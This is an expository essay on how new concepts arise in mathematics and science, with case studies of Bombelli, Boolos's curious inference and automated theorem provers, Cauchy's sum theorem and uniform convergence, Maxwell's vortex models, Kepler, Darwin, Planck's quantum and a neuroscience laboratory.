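Cubing 2 + √−1 gives 2 + 11√−1, which equals 2 + √−121, so 2 + √−1 is a cube root of 2 + √−121. Likewise, 2 − √−1 is a cube root of 2 − √−121. When Bombelli added these cube roots, the √−1 terms cancelled, leaving x = 4.

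A clerk with a list of the rules could verify every line, but could not tell whether the rules led to a contradiction. Mathematicians had always been able to rely on √a × √b = √(a × b). Applied to square roots of negative numbers, this gives √−1 × √−1 = √1 = 1. Bombelli's rule gives √−1 × √−1 = −1, so accepting both rules proves that 1 = −1. Somebody had to decide which rule to give up, and checking lines against a list of rules does not help decide which rules belong on the list. Bombelli could at least check his answer, 4, by substituting it into the equation and doing ordinary arithmetic.

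His book appeared in 1572, almost twenty years after he wrote it, according to Fiocca (2022), in *From Scipione Del Ferro to Rafael Bombelli*. The textbook chapter *Complexes* credits René Descartes with introducing the word "imaginary" for such numbers in 1637. A settled understanding took much longer. In 1797 Caspar Wessel presented a way to picture them as points on a plane, where multiplying by √−1 is a quarter-turn. Jean-Robert Argand published the same idea in 1806, and Carl Friedrich Gauss made it respectable in 1831. Two years later William Rowan Hamilton presented a version that needs no picture, in which a complex number is just a pair of ordinary numbers with this rule for multiplication:

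> (a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

Bombelli's 2 + √−1 becomes the pair (2, 1). Its square is (3, 4), and multiplying by (2, 1) again gives (2, 11), as before. Any proof about ordinary numbers that uses √−1 can be rewritten with pairs, so Bombelli's rules were already safe to use.

Hamilton's pairs define the new concept in terms of old ones, as Rips and Hespos would expect, but they came about 260 years after Bombelli, who did not need them. He used √−1 as a placeholder, much as a pupil uses D before understanding density. Several people later supplied the meaning, but not by extending his calculation, and nothing in his working for x³ = 15x + 4 suggests interpreting √−1 as a quarter-turn.

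### Definitions that prove nothing new

A conservative definition adds a symbol but lets nobody prove anything about the old symbols that they could not prove before. The simplest kind is an abbreviation:

> double(n) = n + n

Replacing a new term with the right-hand side of its definition wherever it occurs leaves a correct proof correct. The form of the definition guarantees this. The symbol on the left must be new, and the right-hand side must use only symbols that already have a meaning and variables that also appear on the left. A proof checker, a program that verifies each line of a proof against the rules of a logic, can check these conditions without any information about what the symbols are for.

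Some sentences look like definitions but fail this test:

> Let z be the number for which z × 0 = 1.

If z is defined as the number for which z × 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, because any number times 0 is 0. A proof checker rejects such a definition unless somebody first proves that exactly one such number exists. It also rejects the definition g(n) = g(n) + 1, in which the new symbol g appears on both sides, because subtracting g(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1.

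The test strictly checks whether a definition is safe, but not whether it is useful. Suppose someone calls a whole number "brindled" if it is a multiple of 7 or three more than a square. This definition passes as easily as the definition of a prime number. Mathematicians have found thousands of theorems about primes and are unlikely to find many about brindled numbers, but the form of the two definitions doesn't show this difference.

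Fodor could accept all of this, since an abbreviation adds no expressive power. But a new symbol can add expressive power if the language is restricted. The equation x³ = 3x + 1 has three real solutions. In 1843 Pierre Wantzel proved that the solutions of such an equation cannot be written using only whole numbers, arithmetic and roots of positive numbers. Cardano's formula gives them if roots of negative numbers are also allowed. Adding √−1 therefore makes it possible to write formulas for solutions that the old symbols could not express, even though it lets us prove nothing new about real numbers.

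### What lemmas save

Mathematicians also save work with lemmas, which are statements that they prove once and then use as often as they like. Suppose that 0 has some property and that whenever a number n has it, n + 1 has it too. To show that 1,048,576 has the property, one could apply the rule 1,048,576 times. It is much quicker to prove a series of lemmas:

> If n has the property, so does n + 2. (Use the rule twice.)
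> If n has the property, so does n + 4. (Use the previous lemma twice.)
> If n has the property, so does n + 8. (Use the previous lemma twice.)

The twentieth lemma goes from 0 to 1,048,576 in a single step. The proof takes 41 steps, two for each lemma and one to apply the last.

Logicians call the use of a lemma a "cut". In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that, in the standard logic of his day, anyone can mechanically turn a proof with cuts into a cut-free proof of the same result. In the example, this means replacing each lemma with its own proof until only the original rule is left, used 1,048,576 times. Apart from the particular objects it mentions, every statement in a cut-free proof is a piece of the premises or of the conclusion, so the proof contains no idea that was not already in the question.

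New ideas are therefore dispensable in principle within that logic, but avoiding them can make proofs enormously longer. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of short proofs whose cut-free versions grow like a tower of exponents (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), with the tower getting taller as the original proofs get longer. A worker restricted to ideas in the question could then reach the answer in theory, but for some theorems the proof would be too long to complete in practice.

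### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the philosopher George Boolos published an example where lemmas of the ordinary kind are not enough either. It has five premises. Written with ordinary numbers, they are:

> f(x, 1) = 2
> f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
> f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))
> 1 has the property d.
> If x has the property d, so does x + 1.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has the property d. This is obviously true to anyone who sees that f(5, 5) is a whole number, since one can get to any whole number from 1 by repeatedly adding 1. The trouble is the size of the number. The premises give these values:

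| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, y) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, y) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, y) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, y) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

The third number in the fifth row, f(5, 3), already equals f(4, 4), the tower at the end of the fourth row, and f(5, 5) comes two places later. A proof that adds 1 at a time would need more steps than there are atoms in the universe. The premises use only first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects but not about all properties of objects. Boolos estimated that any derivation in a standard first-order system, even one that allows lemmas, needs at least f(4, 4) symbols.

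Second-order logic can also make statements about all properties, and there the proof is short. Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, puts it at a page or two and checks it by machine. It depends on two definitions:

A property is *inductive* if 1 has it and x + 1 has it whenever x does. p(x, y) means that f(x, y) has every inductive property.

Call a row x of the table "good" if p(x, y), considered as a property of y, is itself inductive. The proof then goes as follows:

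1. The property d is inductive, by the last two premises. So it is enough to show p(5, 5).
2. Row 1 is good. It starts with 2, which has every inductive property because 1 does. Each later number is two more than the one before, so it has every inductive property if the one before does.
3. If row x is good, so is row x + 1. This row also starts with 2. Suppose that f(x + 1, y) has every inductive property. Because row x is good, p(x, …) is one of those properties, so f(x, f(x + 1, y)) has every inductive property. By the third premise, that number is f(x + 1, y + 1), the next in the row.
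4. Using step 3 four times shows that row 5 is good. So p(5, 1) is true, therefore p(5, 2), and so on up to p(5, 5).

The clever move is in step 3, where "every inductive property" includes the property that the proof has just defined. The proof doesn't require computing any large numbers. Benzmüller and Kerber (2001) point out in *A Lost Proof* that the example belongs to a series in which the lengths of the first-order proofs exceed any limit. Replacing the fives with sixes adds only a couple of steps to the short proof.

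People recognise at once that the inference is valid, so Boolos thought that no standard first-order system could be a good idealisation of how they do it. This seems right, at least for systems in which the reasoner has to write out every step. It also suggests that a supervisor who demanded only first-order steps would rule out reasoning that people find easy and a machine can check.

### How much help the provers needed

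A short proof can exist without a search finding it. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to five automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by applying logical rules. All five worked in higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic and so could express both of his definitions from the start. Without help, none of the provers available at the time could solve the problem.

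Benzmüller and colleagues then supplied the definitions and gave each prover 300 seconds of computing time. In the second and fourth rows, they stated only that something with the required meaning exists.

| Help supplied | E | Leo-III | Zipperposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two definitions | 13.8 s | 231.0 s | 85.7 s |
| The same two, as statements of existence | no proof | 215.8 s | no proof |
| One definition combining both | 0.3 s | no proof | no proof |
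| The combined one, as a statement of existence | 0.2 s | no proof | no proof |

The other two provers, cvc5 and Vampire, are not among the successes listed for these timed runs, though a reviewer got a proof from an earlier version of Vampire with special settings. Benzmüller and colleagues had not expected the provers to do so well. E's proof with two definitions took 45 inferences. Given those definitions, E derived on its own lemmas close to steps 1 to 3 above, which Boolos had worked out by hand.

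The four kinds of help are logically equivalent but not equally useful. Combining the definitions made the prover E about 46 times faster, but the two other provers that had succeeded with separate definitions failed with the combined ones. In the egg experiments, how people packaged the idea "stripes × length" similarly affected what they could find next.

A lack of expressive power cannot explain the failures on its own. Benzmüller and colleagues blame the way the provers search. The provers' designers strongly emphasize avoiding cuts, so a program mostly takes apart and recombines what it has been given. This keeps the search manageable, whereas a program free to propose any definition would have infinitely many to choose from, nearly all of them like "brindled". But avoiding cuts also removes some short proofs from the search.

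They also argue that Boolos's definitions are "less out of the blue than they might seem". When the premises build up a function step by step from a starting value, it is generally a good idea to define the matching notion of an inductive property and then ask whether the function's values have every such property. A program could follow this recipe without understanding it. If the recipe works on other problems, choosing a definition is sometimes routine too, at least for someone who has seen similar problems.

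Benzmüller and colleagues left that test for future work. When Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2025) automated the problem in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a person still proposed the definitions. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), a person also supplies one definition, and the provers then find the remaining lemmas and finish in milliseconds. These results cover one famous problem and one type of program. They don't show that machines in general cannot propose definitions, because the AI systems behind the machine-checked proofs of 2026 search in other ways.

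### A hidden assumption in Cauchy's proof

Boolos's definitions came from looking for a shorter route to a true conclusion, but other concepts have come from a proof whose conclusion was false. Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave such a proof in an 1821 textbook, about adding up infinitely many continuous functions. A function is continuous if a small enough change in x makes only a small change in its value, so that its graph has no jumps. Cauchy concluded that if a series of continuous functions converges, meaning that its running totals settle to a definite sum, then the sum is continuous too.

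In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem has exceptions. His example was this series:

> sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term of the series is a smooth wave, but the sum is x/2 between −π and π, and at π it drops suddenly and starts rising again from a lower value. *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) notes that Cauchy did not comment on his theorem for several decades.

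Philipp Ludwig von Seidel published an analysis of the proof in 1847, titled *Note über eine Eigenschaft der Reihen, welche discontinuirliche Functionen darstellen*. He knew the theorem could not hold in general, because Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet had proved that series like Abel's do converge. The proof therefore had to contain a hidden assumption, which Seidel says is not hard to find once one looks for it.

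He splits the sum F into S, the total of the first n terms, and R, the remainder. If x changes by a small amount h, then:

> change in F = change in S + R(x + h) − R(x)

Cauchy argues that each part on the right can be made as small as one likes. The change in S is small if h is small enough, because S is a sum of finitely many continuous functions. Each remainder is small if n is large enough, because the series converges. He concludes that the change in F is small, so F is continuous.

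A simpler series than Abel's shows where this goes wrong. Let its running totals be x, x², x³ and so on, for x between 0 and 1. They shrink to 0 if x is less than 1 but stay at 1 if x is exactly 1, so the sum jumps at the end. The table gives the number of terms needed to bring the remainder below 0.1:

| x | Terms needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 2,302 |
| 1 | 1 |

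Suppose someone tries to carry out Cauchy's proof at x = 1, with 0.99 as the nearby point. They need 230 terms to make the remainder at 0.99 small. But those terms add up to x²³⁰, which is so steep near 1 that the nearby point has to be within about 0.0005 of 1 to keep the change in the sum below 0.1. The remainder there is large again, and making it small takes about 5,000 terms. The sum of those terms is even steeper, so the point has to move closer again, where they need about 110,000 terms. They can meet any one requirement this way, but never all of them at once.

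Cauchy's argument works if the same number of terms gives the required accuracy at every nearby point. Seidel showed that this is the missing assumption. He also showed that if a series of continuous functions has a sum that jumps, the series must converge arbitrarily slowly near the jump, as in the table. Mathematicians now use the term uniform convergence for the case where the same number of terms gives the required accuracy for all x.

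In modern notation the error is a single step, from "for every x there is an n" to "there is one n that works for every x", and any proof checker would reject it. Cauchy's readers had to check the argument by judgement, in ordinary prose, where the two claims are easy to confuse. Each part of the proof seemed sound to competent readers when they considered it separately. They found the error only because they had other evidence that the conclusion was false.

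Some historians deny that Cauchy made a mistake. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* recounts that he rejected the supposed counterexamples on the grounds that the series did not converge everywhere. He reasoned with infinitely small quantities, and if x may be infinitely close to the jump, the condition that the series "always" converges is much stricter. According to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours*, Abraham Robinson's modern theory of infinitely small numbers makes this condition equivalent to uniform convergence. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness, whom *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) discusses, also thought that the word "always" implicitly meant uniform convergence. Cauchy published a modified statement of the theorem in 1853, and scholars still disagree about what he had changed. If the charitable reading is right, Cauchy's proof and Abel's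 objection were both sound on their own terms, and even checks by expert judgement can conflict when the experts attach different meanings to one word.

### Lakatos's account and a historian's correction

The philosopher Imre Lakatos treated this episode as a model of how mathematicians discover concepts. He describes the pattern in *Another case-study in the method of proofs and refutations* (2015), an appendix to his book *Proofs and Refutations*. Somebody makes a conjecture and supports it with a rough proof that breaks it into smaller claims, or lemmas. When counterexamples to the conjecture turn up, mathematicians search the proof for the "guilty lemma", which may have been left unstated, and make it a condition of the theorem. Uniform convergence is such a condition, which Lakatos calls a "proof-generated concept".

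Counterexamples do not always lead to new concepts. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, explains that Lakatos contrasted Seidel with Abel, who dealt with the exceptions by restricting Cauchy's theorem to a class of series for which he knew it held. The restricted theorem was correct but excluded many functions for which Cauchy's result also holds. Lakatos thought Seidel did better by asking which step of the proof the counterexample broke.

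Seidel's own note supports this account of what he did, but the account explains less well how mathematicians in general arrived at the concept. Emanuel Björling had already contributed to it, in a proof that *A new look at E.G. Björling and the Cauchy sum theorem* dates to 1846, and George Gabriel Stokes published related work in 1847. The version that became standard came from Karl Weierstrass in Berlin. In *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures*, Viertel (2020) studied notes that Weierstrass's students took between 1861 and the mid-1880s. He found no sign that Weierstrass explicitly referred to Cauchy's theorem or to the work of Seidel or Stokes, and concluded that this was an independent line of development.

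Viertel also questions the usual date for Weierstrass's discovery. Weierstrass's collected works include a paper dated 1841 that uses uniform convergence, but they were published in 1894, after revisions. The paper uses vertical bars for absolute values, as in |x|, which don't appear in his students' notes until the late 1860s. It also uses a term for uniform convergence that first appears in notes from 1870–71. The earliest firm evidence is a set of lecture notes from 1861, in which Weierstrass requires that the same n work for all values of x.

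This correction weakens Lakatos's historical account more than his idea. In the 1861 lectures, Weierstrass wanted to know when one may differentiate an infinite series term by term (find its rate of change by adding up those of its terms). He noted that applying the usual rules to infinite sums is not rigorous and often gives wrong results, and he began by asking when such a sum is continuous. So he too was looking for the condition that a piece of reasoning needed, although he apparently did not reach it through Seidel's work. Lakatos was relaxed about such discrepancies and wrote that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". In *Lakatos as historian of mathematics*, Larvor agrees with him that philosophy should be tested against history, but argues that Lakatos's own view of mathematics fails the test.

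### Why uniform convergence won

Local checking allows people to introduce new definitions, and a check that fails can provoke one, but it does not choose among them. Several conditions would have repaired Cauchy's theorem, and a proof checker would accept them all. Abel's restriction to safe series is one of them. Uniform convergence is much less restrictive, but it still demands more than the theorem needs. Take a series with these running totals:

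> nx ÷ (1 + n²x²)

For any fixed x, the partial sums shrink to 0, so the series sums to 0 everywhere and its sum has no jumps. But however large n is, the sum of the first n terms is ½ at x = 1/n, so no single number of terms brings the partial sum close to 0 for every x. Seidel had explicitly left open whether a series could converge arbitrarily slowly without its sum jumping. In the 1880s Cesare Arzelà found a condition, weaker than uniform convergence, that holds in exactly the cases where the sum is continuous.

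Arzelà's condition is the better choice for someone who only wants to repair the theorem, but mathematicians prefer uniform convergence because it is simple and helps with other problems. The 1861 notes already use it for rates of change, and notes from Weierstrass's 1865 lectures use it to find the area under the graph of an infinite sum by adding up the areas under its terms. Lakatos allowed for this in a later stage of his pattern, where mathematicians examine proofs of other theorems and find the same concept in them. Others took some time to see how useful uniform convergence was. An 1865 textbook that promised a rigorous treatment did not include it, and Viertel cites an earlier study that attributes its wide acceptance to a paper Weierstrass published in 1880.

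Lakatos's method also leaves open how far to extend a concept. He studied a formula for polyhedra, solid shapes with flat faces, and described mathematicians stretching the word "polyhedron" to cover picture frames and stranger objects as counterexamples came up. Currie points out that the method doesn't prevent someone from stretching the word to cover continuous functions, and then having to invent faces and edges for them. He doubts that any general rule could separate interesting extensions from merely annoying ones. His best suggestion is that interesting extensions lead to new conjectures worth pursuing, and people can find out whether an extension does so only by working with it for a while.

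## Case histories of scientists and research groups

Viertel could correct the date of Weierstrass's work on uniform convergence only because some of Weierstrass's students had kept their lecture notes. Studying how a scientist formed a concept requires records like these, and every kind of record is incomplete.

### What the records can show

Historians work from notebooks, letters, drafts and instruments. Nersessian (2002), in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, points out that these sources can be used to follow a practice for longer than a lifetime, and so for longer than anyone could observe a laboratory. But scientists write down only part of what they think, and they tidy it up. She notes that the thought experiments behind major changes survive mainly as polished, working stories composed after the problem was solved. Scientists rarely describe the versions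 that failed.

Recording scientists at work avoids some of the problems of relying on their memories. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He reports in *How scientists think* that the weekly laboratory meetings gave a fuller picture of how ideas developed than interviews, lab books or papers did. At one meeting, a group arrived at a new account of a disease. Dunbar asked the researcher whose project it was how this had happened, and asked again after one, three and nine months. The researcher never recalled the analogies that people had used, or that several of them had done the reasoning together. A historian relying only on this researcher's memory might have attributed the new account to one person's sudden insight.

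Some of the evidence for the restructuring view comes from such histories, so it probably exaggerates how much great scientists did alone. Recordings of meetings have the opposite bias, because they miss what participants work out on their own afterward.

Both kinds of evidence also overrepresent successful work. A naturalist's notebooks are rarely published if the theory came to nothing. Dunbar reduced this bias more than most by choosing projects that were just starting. Of the four he followed in one laboratory, two led to discoveries, one failed and one had made little progress by the end. But he had picked the laboratories because they were outstanding. We can't learn from any of these records how often years of solitary work, or a lively meeting, produce nothing.

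### Maxwell's vortices and idle wheels

In the 1850s most physicists who worked on electricity and magnetism thought the forces acted directly across empty space. Michael Faraday thought that something was happening in the space itself, along the lines that iron filings trace around a magnet. Maxwell wanted to put this idea into mathematics. He ended up with the concept of the electromagnetic field, which has a value at every point in space, stores energy there and passes effects from one point to the next.

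He got there by imagining a machine, which he described in a series of papers in 1861 and 1862. Nersessian (2015) argues in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice* that no existing mechanical system was similar enough to electromagnetism for him to copy its equations. He had to construct a system to compare electromagnetism with, by combining what was known about electricity and magnetism with what was known about the mechanics of fluids, machines and elastic materials. She divides this work into three models.

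The first model is a fluid in which tiny vortices spin around the lines of force. A spinning blob of fluid widens around the middle and shortens along its axis, so the medium pulls inwards along each line and pushes outwards between neighbouring lines. This fits the way magnets attract and repel. The model did not explain how electric currents produce magnetism, or how one vortex affects the next.

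Neighbouring vortices that spin in the same direction would grind against each other, because their surfaces move in opposite directions where they touch. Engineers solve this problem in gears with an idle wheel, a small wheel between two gears that lets both turn the same way. In the second model, Maxwell put a layer of small round particles between the vortices. A stream of these particles represents an electric current. Moving particles set the vortices spinning, just as a current produces magnetism. When the spin of a vortex changes, it pushes the particles along, just as a changing magnetic field produces a current. Maxwell did not claim that such particles exist in nature.

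The second model still did not cover static electricity, so in the third Maxwell made the vortices elastic. In an insulator the particles cannot travel, but they can shift slightly and distort the vortices, which spring back. The shift amounts to a brief current. As *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies* recounts, he used this conjecture to add a term to Ampère's law, which relates currents to magnetism. Elastic materials also carry waves. From electrical measurements, he calculated that waves in his medium would travel at about 311,000 kilometres per second. This was close to the figure he had for the speed of light, about 315,000, so he concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium.

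A few years later Maxwell derived the equations again from general assumptions about energy, without vortices or wheels. This was about nine years after his first paper on Faraday's lines of force. Nersessian thinks he could find the general version only because he had built the models first.

Many of Maxwell's individual moves are easy to check. A physicist of 1861 who had never heard of a field could judge whether a spinning fluid bulges and whether an idle wheel lets two gears turn the same way. *Refining the role of analogy in Quinean bootstrapping* (2026), a conference abstract, cites Maxwell as someone who used analogies productively before settling what they meant, and concludes that such an analogy can suggest new structures to a thinker who does not yet understand the target concept. On this reading, the idle wheels were placeholders. A local checker could not have judged whether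 adding them was a good idea, because that depended on the next model and the one after it.

Textbooks now reach the extra term by a much shorter route. Suppose a current flows along a wire and charges a metal plate, with a gap between it and a second plate. Ampère's original law relates the magnetic effect around a loop to the current through any surface that has the loop as its edge:

A flat surface bounded by a loop around the wire cuts the wire, so it has a current through it. A surface bounded by the same loop that bulges out and passes through the gap has no current through it. So the loop both has a magnetic effect around it and has none.

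The contradiction disappears if a changing electric field in the gap counts as a current, which anyone who understands the law can check. Maxwell did not find the idea this way, though, and the argument is short partly because its readers already have the concept of an electric field.

The publication dates and an early mistake support Nersessian's view that Maxwell found the concept by reasoning from his mechanical models. In *Maxwell and "the Method of Physical Analogy"*, she was surprised how many commentators dismissed his analogies as at best "merely suggestive". If they are right, the models do not show how he found the concept. But the first two models appeared in the spring of 1861 and the elastic one only in January 1862, so he had probably not planned the elastic model when he published the others. According to the website CogSci Summaries, Nersessian also argues that Maxwell at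 first gave the new current the wrong direction, and that the mistake makes sense if he was reasoning from the model.

### Kepler's force and Darwin's notebooks

Kepler took longer than Maxwell to reach his new concept, a physical force that moves the planets. Saturn is about nine and a half times as far from the sun as the Earth is. If it travelled at the Earth's speed, it would go round in nine and a half years, but it takes almost thirty. In 1596 Kepler suggested that a "moving soul" in the sun drives the planets and has less effect on the distant ones. By 1609 he was writing about a *vis motrix*, or moving force. In 1621 he reissued the 1596 book and told readers in a note to replace the word "soul" with "force", because the cause weakens with distance, as light does, and must therefore be something physical.

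Kepler worked on the comparison with light for much of those 25 years, and Gentner (1997) uses his case to show how analogy promotes conceptual change. He kept looking for places where the comparison failed. An obstacle blocks light, but a planet doesn't stop when another passes between it and the sun. Light spreads out in all directions and weakens with the square of the distance, but he needed a force that weakened in simple proportion to the distance. A colleague could have checked each of these objections separately. They led him to a force that pushes planets along their orbits, unlike Newton's, which pulls them towards the sun, but his concept did make the motion of the planets a matter for physics.

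Darwin opened his first notebook on the transformation of species in July 1837 and drew a branching tree of descent in it that summer. He also tried, and soon dropped, a theory that simple living particles arise spontaneously and have a fixed lifespan. On 28 September 1838, while reading Thomas Malthus on population, he wrote that the pressure of numbers acts like a hundred thousand wedges, forcing well-adapted forms into the gaps in nature. He wrote a sketch of the theory in 1842, a long essay in 1844 and *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. He reached the central idea about 15 months after opening the notebook and published the book 21 years later. In those 21 years he also worked out why the descendants of one species grow apart.

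In old age Darwin recalled that he had first understood how breeders select animals and had then looked for something similar in nature. But in his notebooks, the comparison with breeders becomes prominent only some weeks after he read Malthus, and several historians think he remembered the order wrongly. Like Dunbar's researcher, he remembered a more direct path to his idea than the one he had taken.

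The core of the theory takes three lines:

Organisms of the same kind differ, and their offspring tend to inherit the differences. More organisms are born than can survive. So differences that help an organism survive become more common.

An educated reader in 1838 could have understood each line and found it sound. Natural selection therefore seems like a new combination of old ideas, but it also involved a less obvious change in the idea of a species. Someone who thinks of a species as a fixed type will treat differences between its members as accidents and see no reason to write down the first line. Alfred Russel Wallace, who like Darwin had Malthus in mind, reached nearly the same theory in 1858. This shows that the concept did not depend on one exceptional person, but it doesn't show that someone could have found it without the years both men had spent collecting specimens and comparing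 varieties.

### When every use of a concept seems right

In a 1964 essay, Kuhn described how a concept can fail even when people apply it correctly each time. He discussed Galileo's thought experiment about two falling bodies, given here with made-up numbers. Body A drops straight down for 5 metres. Body B starts at the same height and slides down a frictionless slope 10 metres long. If a falling body gains 10 metres per second every second, A takes one second and B takes two. The question is which body is faster.

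| Way of telling | A | B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the bottom | 1 second | 2 seconds | A |
| Whole distance divided by whole time | 5 metres per second | 5 metres per second | neither |
| Time to cover 5 metres (for B, the last 5) | 1 second | 0.59 seconds | B |

Before Galileo, scholars who followed Aristotle used all these ways of telling which body is faster and did not distinguish between them. The ways give the same answer for bodies that set off together along equal paths at steady speeds. Kuhn argued that the old concept of speed therefore did not contradict itself, since it would have worked in a world where nothing sped up or slowed down. The thought experiment reveals a conflict between the concept and the actual world. It can do so without new measurements because people already knew, if only vaguely, that falling bodies speed up.

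If three people each checked one row of the table, they would all pass their row. The problem appears only when someone compares the answers and sees that A, B and "neither" cannot all be right, and this person doesn't need the new concept either. So several people with a narrow view and one who collects their results can expose a faulty concept. To repair it, somebody also had to think of the slope, because the table doesn't show that speed at an instant and average speed are different things.

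Galileo published this dialogue in 1632 to persuade others, long after he had begun studying acceleration. It is therefore good evidence of how a thought experiment can teach others a distinction, but weaker evidence of how he came to draw it himself.

### Planck's calculation and its later readers

In the cases so far, a scientist had at least a rough idea before the finished equations. Planck may have had the equations before the idea. He was trying to explain the light and heat that a hot cavity gives off at each frequency. He imagined a cavity containing electrical resonators, each tuned to one frequency, and used ordinary electrodynamics to relate the radiation to a resonator's average energy, U. He then needed to know how U depends on the temperature, T. In thermodynamics, dS/dU = 1/T, so he could work this out if he knew the resonator's entropy, S.

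In 1899 Planck believed that his theory allowed only one formula for S. It led to the radiation law that physicists already accepted. A few months later, precise measurements in the infrared disagreed with that law, and he realised that his theory allowed infinitely many formulas. He then looked at how quickly dS/dU changes as U changes. In the old law this rate was proportional to 1/U. At low frequencies the new measurements implied 1/U². In the autumn of 1900 he chose an expression that behaves like the first when U is small and like the second when U is large. In later notation, where ν is the frequency and h and k are constants:

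> d²S/dU² = −k ÷ (U × (U + hν))

Working back to dS/dU and setting it equal to 1/T gives:

> U = hν ÷ (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

Experimenters in Berlin confirmed the resulting law at once, but he still had to justify it. On 14 December he presented a derivation modelled on the work of Ludwig Boltzmann, who had related entropy to the number of ways, W, in which energy can be distributed. Planck divided the total energy into P equal elements and counted the ways to share them among N resonators:

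> S = k ln W, where W = (N + P − 1)! ÷ ((N − 1)! × P!)

Two resonators can share three energy elements in four ways (3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 3). If each element has size hν and there are many resonators and elements, counting the ways to share them leads to the formula Planck had already guessed for U, the average energy of a resonator.

Physicists now take this to mean that a resonator can have an energy of 0, hν, 2hν and so on, but nothing in between. Klein (1961), in *Max Planck and Beginnings of the Quantum Theory*, writes that the concept of energy quanta first appeared in physics on that day. Kuhn disagreed in a 1978 book, arguing that Planck still thought of energy as continuous and divided it up only to count, much as someone might sort people by height to the nearest centimetre without believing that heights come in whole centimetres. In Kuhn's account, Albert Einstein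 and Paul Ehrenfest recognised in 1906 that the law requires discontinuous energy. Without that restriction, every resonator would have an average energy of kT, whereas Planck's formula gives only 0.034 kT when hν is five times kT.

Galison, in *Kuhn and the quantum controversy*, called Kuhn's book a major and already controversial reassessment. Gearhart (2002), in *Planck, the quantum, and the historians*, looked back on more than twenty years of debate. Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues (2000), in *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity*, describe three camps. Klein and most physicists who write history think Planck introduced discontinuous energy. Allan Needell and Peter Galison think the question has no definite answer, because Planck was not concerned with the detailed behavior of a single resonator. Kuhn and Olivier Darrigol think he assumed continuous energy.

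Kuhn had three main arguments. Planck's relation between radiation and resonators came from electrodynamics, in which energy is continuous. Planck was imitating Boltzmann, for whom energy elements were a convenience. And in 1906 Planck explicitly described his elements as intervals. Darrigol accepts Kuhn's conclusion but finds a flaw in the reasoning. If Planck had followed Boltzmann faithfully, the size of the elements would have dropped out of the final formula, and he would have got the wrong law. Darrigol puts more weight on a sentence that historians in the first camp almost never quote. In it, Planck says that if dividing the total energy by hν does not give a whole number, one can take a neighbouring whole number. He would not have needed this if he had believed energy came only in whole elements. Klein answered that Kuhn tried too hard to make Planck consistent, and that Planck may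 not always have been clear about what he was doing.

The disagreement matters less than it seems to for the question of where concepts come from, because in every version Planck did the calculation before anyone fully understood it, as Bombelli did with √−1. Klein also held that Planck was not fully aware of how revolutionary his step was, and Planck wrote near the end of his life that the break had been much more radical than he first suspected.

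The new concept also could not simply be read off Planck's formulas. Darrigol describes Planck's theory as incomplete in a way that hid its potential contradictions. For instance, if Planck had said that collisions with gas molecules keep the resonators at a steady temperature, he would have had to derive the wrong law. A checker with only his stated steps would have had no reason to ask about collisions. Einstein and Ehrenfest found the implication because they used physics from outside the paper. Recognition then spread slowly. Hendrik Lorentz gave an influential lecture in 1908, and a 1911 conference was the first international meeting at which physicists widely agreed that the foundations needed revising. Büttner and colleagues conclude that the crisis came after the first quantum revolution, whereas Kuhn's general theory would place it before.

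### A laboratory that stopped fighting its data

A research group can also get results before it has the concepts to make sense of them. Nersessian and her team studied two bioengineering laboratories, observing each intensively for two years and following up for two more. They transcribed 148 interviews and 40 research meetings. One laboratory took nerve cells from rat embryos and grew them into networks of 15,000 to 60,000 cells in a dish with 64 electrodes. The researchers wanted to teach the network to respond consistently to a stimulus.

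The cells kept producing bursts, waves of spontaneous activity across the whole dish. The researchers borrowed the idea of noise from engineering and treated the bursts as interference. After more than a year of work, they quieted the bursts with electrical stimulation, but the network still did not learn.

One researcher then built a computer simulation of a dish. He based it mainly on published studies of single nerve cells, brain slices and other simulated networks, and took only the physical layout from the group's own dish. The simulation showed activity moving across the network, which was hard to see in the recordings from separate electrodes. Watching it, the group noticed that similar bursts kept recurring, and that there were only about ten types.

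To track them, the group defined a "centre of activity trajectory", the path that the middle of the activity takes. Suppose three electrodes in a row, at positions 0, 1 and 2, record 6, 3 and 1 signals:

> centre = (0 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.5

If they record 1, 3 and 6 a moment later, the centre has moved to 1.5. The real measure is two-dimensional and more complicated. The group transferred the measure from the simulation to the living dish, adjusted it, and began to use bursts as signals for controlling learning. Slides by Nersessian (2012) place this work between the second and fourth years and quote a researcher's remark that "bursts don't seem as evil as they once did".

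Here the new concepts came from more than one person. One researcher built the simulation, and the group worked together on the statistics and the experiments. A clerk could calculate the centre of activity, and anyone could repeat the experiments. But the decisive step was noticing that bursts resemble one another, which required people to watch the entire network for some time. Sixty-four assistants who each recorded one electrode accurately could have missed the resemblance.

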